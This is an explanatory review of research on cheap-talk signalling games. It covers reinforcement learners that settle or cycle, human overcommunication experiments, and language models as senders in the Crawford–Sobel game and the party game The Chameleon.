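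The sum runs over all available messages m′. The temperature τ controls how random the choice is. Suppose the other five messages still have estimates of −0.05. At the starting temperature of 0.1, the update raises the third message's probability in state 0.4 from 16.7 to 17.3 per cent. The temperature halves about every 139,000 rounds and reaches 0.001 after about 920,000. At that temperature, the same small lead would give the third message a probability of 94 per cent.

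If the receiver never changed, this procedure would lead the sender to its best reply. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, point out that this guarantee no longer holds when every agent is learning. Garrido-Merchán likewise warns that an agent can treat the others as part of a fixed environment only while their policies are frozen. Bhatt and Buro tried to avoid this problem in a comparison method by having the sender and receiver take turns learning, each while the other stayed fixed.

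Condorelli and Furlan's agents both learn all the time, so they were not guaranteed to settle. The theorems Condorelli and Furlan cite on reinforcement learners and informative equilibria cover only parties with the same interests. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011), for example, analyses a game that pays the players only when the receiver's act matches the state. Condorelli and Furlan therefore had to simulate parties with a conflict of interest.

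### Two learners usually find an equilibrium

They ran the six-state game at 101 levels of bias, from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.005, with 1,000 runs at each level. A run ended when both strategies had changed by less than 0.1 per cent for 10,000 consecutive rounds, which typically happened within a million rounds. Every baseline run met this criterion.

Strategies that have stopped changing need not form an equilibrium, so Condorelli and Furlan also calculated how much each agent could still gain by switching to its best reply. At most levels of bias, the gain was practically zero. It was larger near the bias at which full revelation stops being an equilibrium and near the bias at which babbling becomes the only one. Even there, the average gain was at most about 0.00085, less than one per cent of the receiver's loss under babbling on this grid.

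The final strategies nearly always divided the states into consecutive groups, as in a partition equilibrium. With six states, those equilibria can be listed by hand. If two neighbouring groups have n₁ states in the lower and n₂ in the upper, the highest type in the lower group stays with its own message only if the bias b ≤ 0.05 × (n₂ − n₁ + 2), and the lowest type in the upper group does so only if b ≥ 0.05 × (n₂ − n₁ − 2). The table lists full revelation and all the groupings that can be equilibria when the bias is above 0.1.

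| Groups of states | Equilibrium when b is | Receiver's loss | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| each state alone | at most 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| {0}, {0.2, 0.4}, {0.6, 0.8, 1} | at most 0.15 | 0.0167 | 0.56 |
| {0, 0.2}, {0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1} | at most 0.20 | 0.0367 | 0.36 |
| {0}, {0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1} | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.0667 | 0.25 |
| all together (babbling) | any | 0.1167 | 0 |

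At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the learners ended up in the best or second-best equilibrium available. As the bias rose, they tended to switch to the second-best equilibrium shortly before the best one ceased to exist. Condorelli and Furlan suggest that this happens when the sender is nearly indifferent between the two.

The sender's average payoff is higher in the three-group equilibrium than in the next one by 0.02 whatever the bias, because the sender's expected loss in every equilibrium is the receiver's loss plus b². For particular types, though, the margin shrinks as the bias grows. At b = 0.12, a sender who sees 0.4 loses 0.048 by sending the middle message and would lose 0.078 by sending the top one. At b = 0.14 the two losses are 0.058 and 0.068, and at 0.15 they are equal. Near that point, a small error in the estimates is enough to move this type into the top group, and the rest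 of the code has to adjust.

The usual arguments for expecting the most informative equilibrium, including the test by Chen, Kartik and Sobel, therefore predict these learners' behavior well but not perfectly. The learners also differ from human subjects, who, as Condorelli and Furlan note, commonly overcommunicate in laboratory versions of the game, sending more information than the most informative equilibrium allows.

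The main result held under most of the changes that Condorelli and Furlan made to the game. With nine messages for six states, the sender learned to avoid the redundant ones. With only three messages, the sender and receiver tended towards the most informative equilibrium possible with three messages. Replacing the squared loss with an absolute or fourth-power loss made little difference. Changing the number of states to three or nine also made little difference, although the nine-state runs were noisier.

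### Where the two learners fall short

At low bias, the learners communicated less than they could have. Full revelation is an equilibrium of the six-state game up to a bias of b = 0.1, but they played it only when the bias was nearly zero. As the bias grew, they moved to less and less informative equilibria, and by about b = 0.05 they had reached the three-group code that is the best available equilibrium just above b = 0.1. Mutual information fell from 1 to 0.56, but the receiver lost less than this suggests because the three-group code still removes 86 per cent of the variance in the state.

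At low bias, the sender has only a weak incentive to be exact. With full revelation and b = 0.08, it loses 0.0064 by telling the truth and 0.0144 by claiming the next state up. At the starting temperature of 0.1, that difference of 0.008 makes the honest message only 8 per cent more likely than the exaggerated one. The agents have probably formed a coarser code by the time the temperature is low enough for the difference to matter. This would fit Condorelli and Furlan's finding that agents that explored for longer came closer to the best equilibrium.

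When Condorelli and Furlan made higher states steadily less likely, the receiver earned less than it would under babbling, and the sender earned more. They say they have no convincing explanation, but suspect that this happens because the receiver sometimes has several equally good actions.

Ties alone cannot explain the receiver's shortfall, since tied actions give it the same payoff. The outcome also cannot be an exact equilibrium in which the sender exploits the receiver, because a receiver can always secure the babbling payoff by ignoring every message. Either the receiver had learned a poor reply, or the benchmark was slightly too demanding. If the six probabilities are in the ratio 6:5:4:3:2:1, the ideal babbling action is 1/3, but the receiver could choose only multiples of 0.1. The nearest, 0.3, lowers its payoff by about 0.001. Any larger shortfall would have to come from faulty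 learning.

### A receiver that always keeps up

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen let only the sender learn. Their receiver knows the sender's current strategy, but not whether a given message was an experiment, and always chooses the average of the states that could have produced that message. They have in mind a rental platform that suggests prices to hosts. The hosts know that an algorithm is advising them and adapt to it faster than it changes, and there are so many of them that no single host would try to train it.

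Even when the receiver knows the sender's strategy, the game is not Bayesian persuasion, because the sender makes no commitment and learns about each state separately. It doesn't account for how using a message more in one state changes what the receiver infers when the same message is sent in another.

With no bias, this sender cannot keep babbling. Suppose there are six states and six messages, and the sender chooses messages at random, so the receiver always answers 0.5. If chance then raises the probability of the third message in state 0.2 from 16.7 to 20 per cent, the receiver's best answer to that message falls to 0.490, and its best answer to the other five rises to 0.502. In state 0.2, the third message now brings a loss of 0.084 and the others 0.091, so the sender uses the third message still more. In state 0.8, the third message is now the worse choice, so the sender uses it less.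 Both changes make the message a clearer sign of a low state, which strengthens the incentive that produced them. Learners in the previous section often got stuck at this point because the receiver also had no reason yet to respond differently to different messages.

The same process rules out many other poor codes. Calvano and colleagues prove that, with no bias and very little exploration left, the learning can end only at equilibria with three properties:

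- States that share a message are neighbours, with no gaps between them.
- The middle state, 0.5, has a message (or several) to itself. A message that the sender never chooses deliberately leads the receiver to answer 0.5, which is exactly what the sender wants in that state.
- The numbers of states in neighbouring groups differ by at most one. Otherwise the type on the edge of the larger group would do at least as well by joining the smaller one.

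These properties determine the least informative code that can survive. With 21 states, ten lie on each side of the middle, and the coarsest permitted grouping divides each ten into groups of four, three, two and one, starting from the most extreme states. This code leaves the receiver with an expected loss of 0.0018, compared with 0.0917 under babbling, so it removes 98 per cent of the variance. On finer grids, the gap between the least informative code and full revelation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of states.

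In 1,000 simulated runs that began from babbling, the final share ranged from 98.0 to 99.5 per cent, and the lowest value matched the theoretical minimum. Runs that began from full revelation ended between 98.5 and 99.7 per cent. None kept full revelation, even though both parties preferred it.

Exploration causes this. Suppose the sender tells the truth except that, with probability ε, it picks a message at random. The receiver can't tell a random message from an honest one, so on hearing the message for state x it chooses (1 − ε)x + ε/2, which is a little closer to the middle than x. With ε at 6 per cent, the message for 0.05 produces the action 0.077 and the message for 0 produces 0.03. A sender who sees 0.05 therefore gets closer to the right action by claiming 0. If it does, the receiver's action after the message for 0 moves towards the middle, which gives the sender reason to exaggerate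 in other low states too.

On the 21-state grid, choosing at random about 5 per cent of the time is enough to start this. The simulated sender's permanent rate of uniform exploration was only 0.1 per cent, but its early choices were far more random because the temperature started high. By the time the temperature had fallen, the sender had grouped the extreme states together. That grouping is an equilibrium, so the sender had no incentive to change it.

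### Bias and the endless cycle

When the sender wants higher actions than the receiver, the threshold for instability is

b > 1 / (2(K − 1))

This threshold is half the distance between neighbouring states, or 0.025 with 21 states and 0.1 with six. Full revelation stops being an equilibrium at the same point. Above the threshold, Calvano and colleagues prove that a sender with a small but permanent amount of exploration will not settle at any equilibrium. They also prove that if its strategy did settle, it would have to be close to an equilibrium, so the strategy never settles.

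The proof relies on the fact that, above the threshold, every equilibrium groups some states together, so the sender has more messages than it needs. The sender can leave the spare messages unused or treat them as synonyms for messages it already uses, but neither arrangement lasts.

In the three-group equilibrium at b = 0.12, the receiver's actions are 0, 0.3 and 0.8, and some messages go unused. The sender sends these only when exploring uniformly at random, so the receiver learns nothing about the state from them and responds with 0.5. When the state is 0.4, the sender wants an action of 0.52. Its equilibrium message leads to 0.3, so it switches to an unused message, which leads to 0.5.

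Synonyms break down in the same way as babbling. If the sender happens to use one of two synonyms slightly more often in the higher states of a group, the receiver responds to it with a slightly higher action. Higher types then prefer that synonym, and the two meanings move further apart.

In simulations with 21 states, the sender's strategy cycled in a pattern that Calvano and colleagues compare to an escalator. The highest states shared one or more messages, and that part of the strategy stayed fixed. Below a cut-off, the strategy was close to full revelation at any moment but kept changing.

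1. Each low state has its own message. A sender who sees 0 wants the action 0.1, and gets it by sending the message that currently means 0.1.
2. The receiver notices that this message now comes from both 0 and 0.1, and lowers its answer to 0.05. A sender who sees 0.1 wants 0.2, so it moves up to the message that means 0.2. The types above it make similar moves in turn.
3. Nobody deliberately sends the message that used to mean 0. Only exploration produces it, so the receiver's answer drifts to 0.5.
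4. A sender who sees 0.4 wants exactly 0.5, and lower types have by now joined it on its old message. It takes over the abandoned one, which comes to mean 0.4.
5. Lower types begin to copy this message as well, and its meaning starts to sink again.

Sender types keep switching to higher messages, while each message comes to indicate lower types. Eventually the types using a message abandon it, and a type near the middle starts using it.

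In these simulations both parties did better on average than in the best equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel's limit applies only to equilibria, so this result doesn't contradict it. At every point in the cycle some sender type can gain by changing its message, so the cycle continues. The sender also benefits because the receiver still chooses the average state behind each message, which keeps the sender's expected loss equal to the receiver's plus b². The learning sender exploits the informative code gradually, rather than at once as a rational sender would, and the receiver reinterprets the messages after every change.

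The result depends heavily on that last condition. Calvano and colleagues extend their theory to a receiver that has to learn, but only if it eventually learns far faster than the sender. They conjecture, but have not tested, that a receiver that learns more slowly than the sender would make communication worse, either by enlarging the cycles or by causing a collapse into babbling.

### Why one pair settles and the other cycles

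The studies use agents that differ in several ways, and their results appear to contradict each other. At b = 0.12 on a six-state grid, Condorelli and Furlan's learners settle in one of the two best equilibria, but under the theorem a learning sender can't settle at any.

| | Condorelli and Furlan | Calvano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns | sender and receiver, at the same rate | sender only |
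| Receiver's reply | learned from rewards, in steps of 0.1 | best reply to the current strategy, any number |
| Exploration | fades to nothing | continues at a low rate |
| States in the main simulations | 6 | 21 |
| Result above the threshold | at or near an equilibrium | permanent cycle |

Exploration matters most for unused messages. The escalator works only if the sender keeps sending random messages, which teach the receiver to answer an abandoned message with 0.5. In Condorelli and Furlan's runs, the sender eventually stops experimenting. The receiver then learns nothing more about an unused message, and its answer stays where it was. If that answer is 0.3, a sender who sees 0.4 gains nothing by switching to the unused message, and the equilibrium holds.

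The receiver's coarse set of actions probably also keeps synonyms from diverging. Suppose two messages both stand for the group {0.2, 0.4}, and the sender starts to use one of them slightly more often in state 0.4. Calvano and colleagues' receiver might answer that message with 0.31 instead of 0.30, which is enough to start the two meanings drifting apart. Condorelli and Furlan's receiver has no action between 0.3 and 0.4, so once it stops choosing randomly, it answers both messages with 0.3 and the meanings don't start to drift.

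A recent theorem helps explain which equilibria attract learners. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* that a separating equilibrium, in which every sender type has its own message, is variationally stable if and only if it is strict. An equilibrium is strict if every sender type would lose by switching messages and the receiver has a single best action after each message. Two standard families of learning methods, mirror descent and dual averaging, therefore converge to a strict separating equilibrium if they start close enough to it.

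Their experiments on small signalling games, some with PPO, show a similar pattern. In games with a single strict equilibrium, all four algorithms they tested reliably reached it. In games whose only equilibrium required the sender or the receiver to randomise, three failed to reach it and the fourth succeeded only from some starting points. None of the four was Q-learning, so the comparison with the cheap-talk simulations is indirect.

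The theorem still fits the results well. In the six-state game, full revelation is a strict equilibrium when b is below 0.1, so learners that start near it should stay there. Condorelli and Furlan's agents started at random, a case the theorem doesn't cover, and they often ended elsewhere.

At b = 0.12, the three-group equilibrium is not strict on Condorelli and Furlan's grid. The receiver has to answer each unused message with 0, 0.3 or 0.8, because any other single action would give some sender type a reason to send it. Each unused message therefore gets the same answer as a message already in use, and some type is indifferent between the two. Nothing pulls the learners back to such an equilibrium after a small disturbance, so they would naturally keep changing their strategies while exploration lasts. This suggests that their pairs settle mainly because the disturbances stop.

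Neither group ran the other's set-up, so it is still uncertain how much each difference contributes. Keeping a little uniform exploration in Condorelli and Furlan's program would help test this. If two equal learners then began to cycle, the end of exploration would be the main reason why they were stable in the original runs. If they remained stable, the receiver's speed or its coarse actions would matter more.

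### How long to explore, and what small tables leave out

Condorelli and Furlan varied how quickly their agents' exploration decayed, so that training took between about 200,000 and 3.2 million rounds. When exploration decayed more slowly, more runs ended close to an equilibrium, and the equilibria were more informative. Convergence was most reliable at intermediate learning rates.

Calvano and colleagues found that the effect of lowering the sender's temperature more slowly depends on the bias. With shared interests, a sender whose temperature fell very slowly nearly always stopped using grouped codes and reached full revelation. With a conflict of interest, slowing the fall eventually made the cycle worse for the sender. No single schedule is therefore best for someone training such a sender without knowing whether its interests match the receiver's.

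Both groups chose tables of estimates because tables are easy to analyse, but this choice limits their results. Each state has its own entries, so what the sender learns at 0.40 has no effect on its estimates at 0.45. The table also grows quickly with the number of states and messages. Condorelli and Furlan's sender has 36 entries, and a sender with 21 states and 21 messages has 441. If exploration fades at the same speed, the agents visit each entry of a larger table less often, which is how Condorelli and Furlan explain the extra noise in their nine-state runs.

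The agents also get far more practice than most real advisers. Calvano and colleagues ran up to 100 million rounds per simulation, with feedback on the sender's payoff after each round. Neither group's agents remember earlier rounds, so a receiver can't punish a sender for misleading it. This setup fits a large population of strangers better than an adviser with a regular client.

Calvano and colleagues acknowledge doubt about how far their results extend, but expect the forces they isolate to appear in more complex learners too. They also tried giving messages a literal meaning, either by slightly reducing the sender's payoff when it departed from that meaning or by adding some receivers who believed every message. The same patterns appeared, and the sender came to favour the literal vocabulary. A neural network would be a harder test because its states share parameters. Learning a lie that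 raises the sender's payoff at 0.40 would also change what it says at 0.45, so the types could no longer move up one at a time.

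## Language model senders reveal more than equilibrium allows

The language models tested in the Crawford–Sobel game tell the receiver almost everything, so they depart from equilibrium in the opposite direction from babbling collapse. People also overcommunicate, though much less. Economists have long argued about why, and both of their main explanations could apply to language models.

### How much people overcommunicate

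In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) ran a simple version of the game with students in Los Angeles. A computer drew a secret number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the sender. The sender sent the receiver a number, or told the computer to pick one at random from a set such as "5 or 7 or 9". The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most when the action matched the secret number, and senders when the action exceeded it by d. No two students met more than once, so nobody could build a reputation.

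The table compares the correlations in the best equilibrium with those that Cai and Wang observed.

| d | Most informative equilibrium | State and message (predicted / actual) | Message and action (predicted / actual) | State and action (predicted / actual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | full revelation | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | {1, 3}, {5, 7, 9} | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
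| 2 | {1}, {3, 5, 7, 9} | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | babbling | 0 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.54 | 0 / 0.21 |

As theory predicts, communication declined as d grew. But from d = 1.2 upward, senders' messages followed the state more closely than they would in equilibrium, and receivers relied on those messages more than equilibrium predicts.

The two middle rows overstate how much more the senders revealed than equilibrium allows. Cai and Wang treat the equilibrium message for {3, 5, 7, 9} as a random draw from that set, which lowers the predicted correlation. A receiver who knew the code would answer 1 with 1 and any other number with 6, and those actions would correlate with the state at 0.71, barely below the senders' actual 0.73. The evidence at d = 4 is much stronger, because the only equilibrium there conveys no information. Cai and Wang's counts imply that a calibrated receiver,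 which knows what each message means on average, could have removed about 19 per cent of the variance in the state.

This had little effect on average payoffs. At d = 4 the students earned 51.4 points a round, against 50.5 in equilibrium, because the senders' gains from being believed roughly cancelled the receivers' losses. Play did not move towards equilibrium over 31 rounds. When Cai and Wang ran a session in which the sender's information was sometimes wrong, messages stayed just as informative, which counts against the idea that receivers were simply deferring to an expert.

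Cai and Wang tested one explanation, that people reason only a few steps ahead. The simplest sender tells the truth. A level-1 sender expects the receiver to believe the message, so reports the state plus d, up to the maximum of 9. A level-2 sender expects the receiver to allow for that exaggeration, and always says 9. Of the 32 students who played 31 rounds at d = 4, two behaved as truthful senders, eight as level-1 senders and ten as level-2 senders. Four others played the best reply to how receivers actually behaved, and eight fitted no type.

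Whether this mixture reproduces the data depends on how the unclassified students behaved, which Cai and Wang had to assume. If those students were truthful or credulous half the time and random otherwise, the predicted correlation between state and message was 0.39, close to the actual 0.38 in that session. Another plausible assumption gave 0.53, and Cai and Wang call this analysis inconclusive. They also tried a second explanation, in which players judge each other's behaviour correctly but make mistakes when choosing, and make a mistake less often the more it would reduce their payoff. Fitted to the data, it gave a correlation of 0.33, and they found it explained the pattern of communication fairly well.

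### Dislike of lying or limited reasoning

Senders who dislike lying would also reveal too much. In *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) tried to separate that motive from limited reasoning in an experiment with 240 students in Hong Kong. The sender saw a colour, blue or green, and could send "Blue", "Green" or "Either". The receiver chose X, Y or Z. The table gives both players' payoffs for each choice.

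| Receiver's choice | Sender, if blue | Receiver, if blue | Sender, if green | Receiver, if green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| Y | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Z | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In the only equilibrium outcome, the receiver learns nothing, chooses Z and earns 50. In the main treatment, 160 students played in teams of two. Before choosing, each student wrote to their teammate what they expected the other side to do and why, so Lafky and colleagues could check whether a message made sense given what its sender believed.

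Receivers earned 57.6 on average, so the messages helped them. Senders chose the message that was the best reply to their own stated beliefs 85 per cent of the time. They mentioned payoffs in 95 per cent of their written explanations, and a wish to be truthful for its own sake in only 6 per cent.

The payoffs show how selfish senders can reveal the state. Suppose the colour is green and the sender expects the receiver to take messages literally. "Green" leads to Y and earns the sender 10, "Blue" leads to X and earns 30, and "Either" leads to Z and earns 50. Senders who saw green chose "Either" 53 per cent of the time, while those who saw blue nearly always said "Blue". As a result, 92 per cent of the "Either" messages came from senders who saw green, so an alert receiver could work out the colour.

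In that example, the profitable message is also literally true, so the game can't separate the two motives in the case that matters most. Lafky and colleagues did find some sign that students disliked lying. They had each student report the lower of two dice rolls, with higher reports earning more. Students who reported honestly had sent literally true messages in the colour game 89 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for those who lied about the dice. Most of the written evidence still favours strategic reasoning from mistaken beliefs.

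Experiments may also produce overcommunication by making senders choose a number. In a partition equilibrium, senders are deliberately vague, which is awkward to do with a slider. In *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, Minozzi and Woon (2025) gave some senders a slider and others an open text box. The hidden number lay between −100 and 100, and the sender wanted an action 40 or 80 above it.

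The text box increased communication. The correlation between the hidden number and the receiver's action was 0.64 with text and 0.47 with the slider. About 72 per cent of text messages gave a precise number, and only 4 per cent gave an interval. Minozzi and Woon argue that a dislike of lying should be the same in either medium, so they take the difference as evidence for limited reasoning. This argument is weak, since lying in one's own words may feel worse than lying with a slider. The experiment also had only three sessions in each condition.

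### Eight models in the Crawford–Sobel game

Hasani Balyani and colleagues put language models in the sender's role. They began with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B, then added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. The main design used five levels of bias, 200 states and three prompts. One prompt was neutral, one included an instruction to maximise the model's own payoff, and one included a statement that accurate and honest communication was important. Later additions brought the total to 39,569 calls.

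The averages below exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16 per cent of its answers.

| Bias b | Models' normalised mutual information | Most informative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 |

The models' messages became less informative as bias grew, but much more slowly than equilibrium requires. At a bias of b = 0.12, they conveyed about 4.5 times as much information as the best equilibrium allows.

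The models could write any short message, but nearly always sent just a number equal to the state ω plus the bias b. At b = 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of ω + b. At b = 0.12, a sender following this rule would report 0.52 on seeing 0.40. A receiver who knows the rule can subtract 0.12 and recover the state.

Judged by payoffs, the models revealed even more than the mutual information suggests. The sender's median loss at b = 0.12 was 0.0163, of which b² accounts for 0.0144. The remaining 0.0019 is roughly what a calibrated receiver would lose, so the messages removed about 98 per cent of the variance in the state, compared with 58 per cent in the best equilibrium.

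Cai and Wang's d = 1.2 condition is the closest human comparison, because their five states are two units apart and so cover a range of about ten. Their students' messages removed about 80 per cent of the variance in that condition, compared with 75 per cent in the best equilibrium on that grid. The grids differ and the human figure comes from only 70 plays, but the models clearly exceed equilibrium by much more than the students did.

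The models reported ω + b, as Cai and Wang's level-1 senders did. A bare "0.52" could be an exaggerated report of the state, sent on the assumption that the receiver would believe it. It could also be a recommendation of the action that would give the sender its highest payoff, in which case it isn't false. The number alone isn't enough to tell which.

Comparing the prompts doesn't settle the question either. Switching from the payoff prompt to the honesty prompt barely changed how much the messages revealed. The near-uniform reports at b = 0.01 include those under the honesty prompt, so the models added the bias even when told that honesty mattered. That prompt gave the sender's payoff formula but not the receiver's, which may have made recommending an action seem like the natural answer.

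### What exaggerating costs the sender

Whether this was a poor strategy depends on the receiver. A believing receiver takes the number at face value, while a calibrated receiver has learned to subtract the 0.12 that the sender adds. The table compares average losses at b = 0.12 with those under the partition equilibrium and babbling.

| Message | Receiver | Action | Sender's loss | Receiver's loss |
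|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω + 0.12 | believing | ω + 0.12 | 0 | 0.0144 |
| ω + 0.12 | calibrated | ω | 0.0144 | 0 |
| "small" or "large" | in partition equilibrium | 0.13 or 0.63 | 0.0496 | 0.0352 |
| uninformative | ignores messages | 0.5 | 0.0977 | 0.0833 |

The first row allows actions above 1. If the receiver's action were capped at 1, the two losses would be 0.0006 and 0.0132.

Against a calibrated receiver, the sender's average loss is more than three times as large with the partition as with full revelation. The calibrated receiver, like the one in equilibrium, chooses the average of the states behind each message, so the sender's average loss is again the receiver's loss plus b². The sender can't change b², so it does best by revealing the state exactly, which reduces the receiver's loss to zero. If it uses only two words, the receiver's loss is 0.0352, and the sender's loss rises by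 the same amount.

Revealing the state is better for the sender on average, but not in every state. A sender that sees 0.40 wants the receiver to choose 0.52. In the partition equilibrium it says "large", the receiver chooses 0.63, and the sender loses 0.0121, slightly less than the 0.0144 it would lose by revealing the state. A sender that sees 0.90 wants 1.02, also gets 0.63, and loses 0.1521. The partition is better for the sender in about 37 per cent of states, but its large losses in other states outweigh those gains.

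Full revelation is still not an equilibrium. If the receiver always subtracts 0.12, a sender who sees 0.40 can report 0.64 and get the 0.52 it wants. This would not work for long against Hasani Balyani and colleagues' receiver, because they fit it afterwards to the sender's reporting habit. If the sender always reported ω + 0.24, the receiver would subtract 0.24. In effect, the sender chooses a reporting rule and the receiver adapts to it, much as if the sender had committed to the rule in advance.

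The prompt doesn't specify which kind of receiver the model faces, only that the receiver will act after reading the message, so ω + 0.12 is a sensible report. If a fraction p of receivers take the message at face value and the rest subtract 0.12, the sender loses (1 − p) × 0.0144 on average, which is never more than a third of its loss in the partition equilibrium. A truthful sender would lose 0.0144 with a receiver that believes the message and 0.0576 with one that subtracts 0.12. Departing from the equilibrium was therefore not necessarily a mistake, whether the models worked this out or simply reported the sender's preferred action.

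### Ability and inclination

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested whether the models didn't use the partition because they couldn't compute it. They told each model that the equilibrium divides the states into intervals and how many intervals there are. The model still had to find the boundaries.

In a second test, they asked the model for two intervals too many, which makes the equilibrium impossible. At b = 0.12, for example, they asked for four instead of two. The partition formula then gives the first interval a length of (1 − 2.88)/4 = −0.47. A model that only follows instructions would accept the number, but one that does the calculation might notice the negative length.

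The table shows how often each model stated an interval from the true equilibrium. The ranges cover the four positive levels of bias.

| Model | Correct number of intervals | Impossible number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| the four non-reasoning models | under 1% | under 1% |

The first column exactly separates the reasoning models from the non-reasoning models. When GPT-5.5 gave intervals at b = 0.01, it stated the boundaries of the seven-part equilibrium to six decimal places.

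The second column weakens this as evidence of ability. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash overrode the false number with any regularity, sometimes answering with [0, 0.26] or [0.26, 1] when told to expect four intervals. GPT-5.5 accepted the false number and sent labels such as "Interval 9". It may have calculated the partition in the first test, or it may produce some partition for any number it is given. The boundary formula is also standard, so even a correct answer could come from memory.

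With no hint, none of the reasoning models played the equilibrium, although they seemed to understand the game. When asked separately for the two parties' ideal actions, they got both right in 41 of 45 trials. The non-reasoning models got both right in 39 of 60, and Llama-3.3-70B made most of the errors.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models can play strategically but aren't inclined to. The evidence that they lack the inclination is thin, because playing the equilibrium didn't benefit the sender. The hint raised the sender's own loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. A model maximizing only its own payoff would have had good reason to ignore the partition, and a model aiming only to inform the receiver would have ignored it too. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show what these models would do if vagueness increased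 their payoff.

### How the analysis first got it wrong

The first analysis of the hint experiment suggested the opposite conclusion about ability. Hasani Balyani and colleagues used a decoder to measure how much a message reveals. The decoder is a program that plays the calibrated receiver and converts each message into an action. Their original version took the first number in each message and fitted one straight line from those numbers to the states. This works well when every message is a bare number such as 0.52, because the fitted line subtracts the bias.

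With the hint, however, the same model might send "Interval 7" for one state, "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" for another and a bare number for a third. The decoder parsed the first as 7 and the second as 0.51, and put both on the same scale. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated an exact equilibrium interval in 80 per cent of its messages. The decoder gave it a normalised mutual information of only 0.17, compared with 0.53 for the equilibrium itself, so a highly informative sender looked close to babbling.

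The program ran normally despite the error, which Hasani Balyani and colleagues found by scoring the raw text. They extracted each stated interval and checked whether its ends matched those of an equilibrium interval to within 0.005 and whether the true state lay inside it. This scoring uses no fitted model, so a bad fit can't distort it. They then rebuilt the decoder to treat each kind of message separately, using the midpoint for an interval and the average state for a label. With the new decoder, GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.54.

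An alternative decoder also failed on the plain numbers. It used sentence embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning but don't preserve the value of a string such as "0.0592". It made nearly complete revelation look like near-babbling, even at zero bias, where the models reported the state exactly.

The program that counted intervals had a separate fault in that it could never report more than two. It added a penalty of 5.3 for each interval, while the total variation to be explained across 200 states was about 17. Splitting the range in two removes about 12.5 of this, which is more than the penalty, but a third interval removes at most another 2.3. At b = 0.12 the equilibrium has exactly two intervals, so a sender who revealed everything would have appeared to match the theory.

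These errors don't undermine the main finding, because without the hint nearly all the messages were bare numbers, which anyone can compare directly with ω + b.

### Secrets that models should keep

In the Crawford–Sobel game, the sender loses little by revealing the state to a calibrated receiver. In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2026) tested models in The Chameleon, a party game where players can lose by revealing too much. Four players see the same list of 16 words. Three of them know which word is the secret, and the fourth, the chameleon, doesn't. Each player says one word as a clue, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. If they pick correctly, the chameleon can still win by guessing the secret word. The other three therefore need clues that show one another they know the word without giving it away.

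Karabag and colleagues had GPT-5 play the chameleon against three copies of each model, with a hundred games in the experiment's results.

| Model of the three informed players | Caught the chameleon | Caught chameleon guessed the word | Informed players won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45% | 93% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 98% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 83% | 6% |
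| Llama 3.1 70B | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 91% | 2% |

GPT-5 was best at catching the chameleon but never won, because its clues always gave the secret away. The informed players would do better by saying the same meaningless word whatever the secret is. They would catch the chameleon only by luck, a quarter of the time, but the chameleon would guess the secret wrongly 15 times out of 16, so they would win 23 per cent of games.

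The comparison is a little unfair, since Karabag and colleagues' theory lets the players agree on a strategy beforehand and GPT-5 was the strongest chameleon they tried. Still, the results suggest that models reveal information even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. GPT-4o, the only model in both studies, revealed too much in both.

These losses could come from poor judgement about what to hide or from a lack of skill at hiding it. People also find it hard to think of a clue that allies will recognise and a clever outsider won't. A longer 2025 technical report with the same title offers some evidence about the cause. When the instructions asked for different levels of concealment, the level corresponded to a direction in the model's internal activity. Pushing the activity further along that direction made the model conceal more than any instruction had, so the models were able to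 conceal more than they did when prompted. They might still have lost, because a clue that hides too much also fails to convince allies.

*SNEAK* (2026) is a benchmark in which models must inform an intended recipient without making the underlying concept obvious to others. Messages that were very useful to collaborators also tended to reveal a lot to outsiders. This supports the Chameleon result with a different task, but it doesn't replicate the Crawford–Sobel experiment, which has a known equilibrium to compare with.

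No other group appears to have published a replication of that experiment. The four reasoning models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues added behaved like the original ones, which is somewhat reassuring, but they faced the same prompts and 200 states. The code and all the messages are public, so rerunning the experiment on later models would be straightforward. Changing the prompts' wording would be more informative, for instance by asking for advice in ordinary language without showing the model a formula that contains ω + b.

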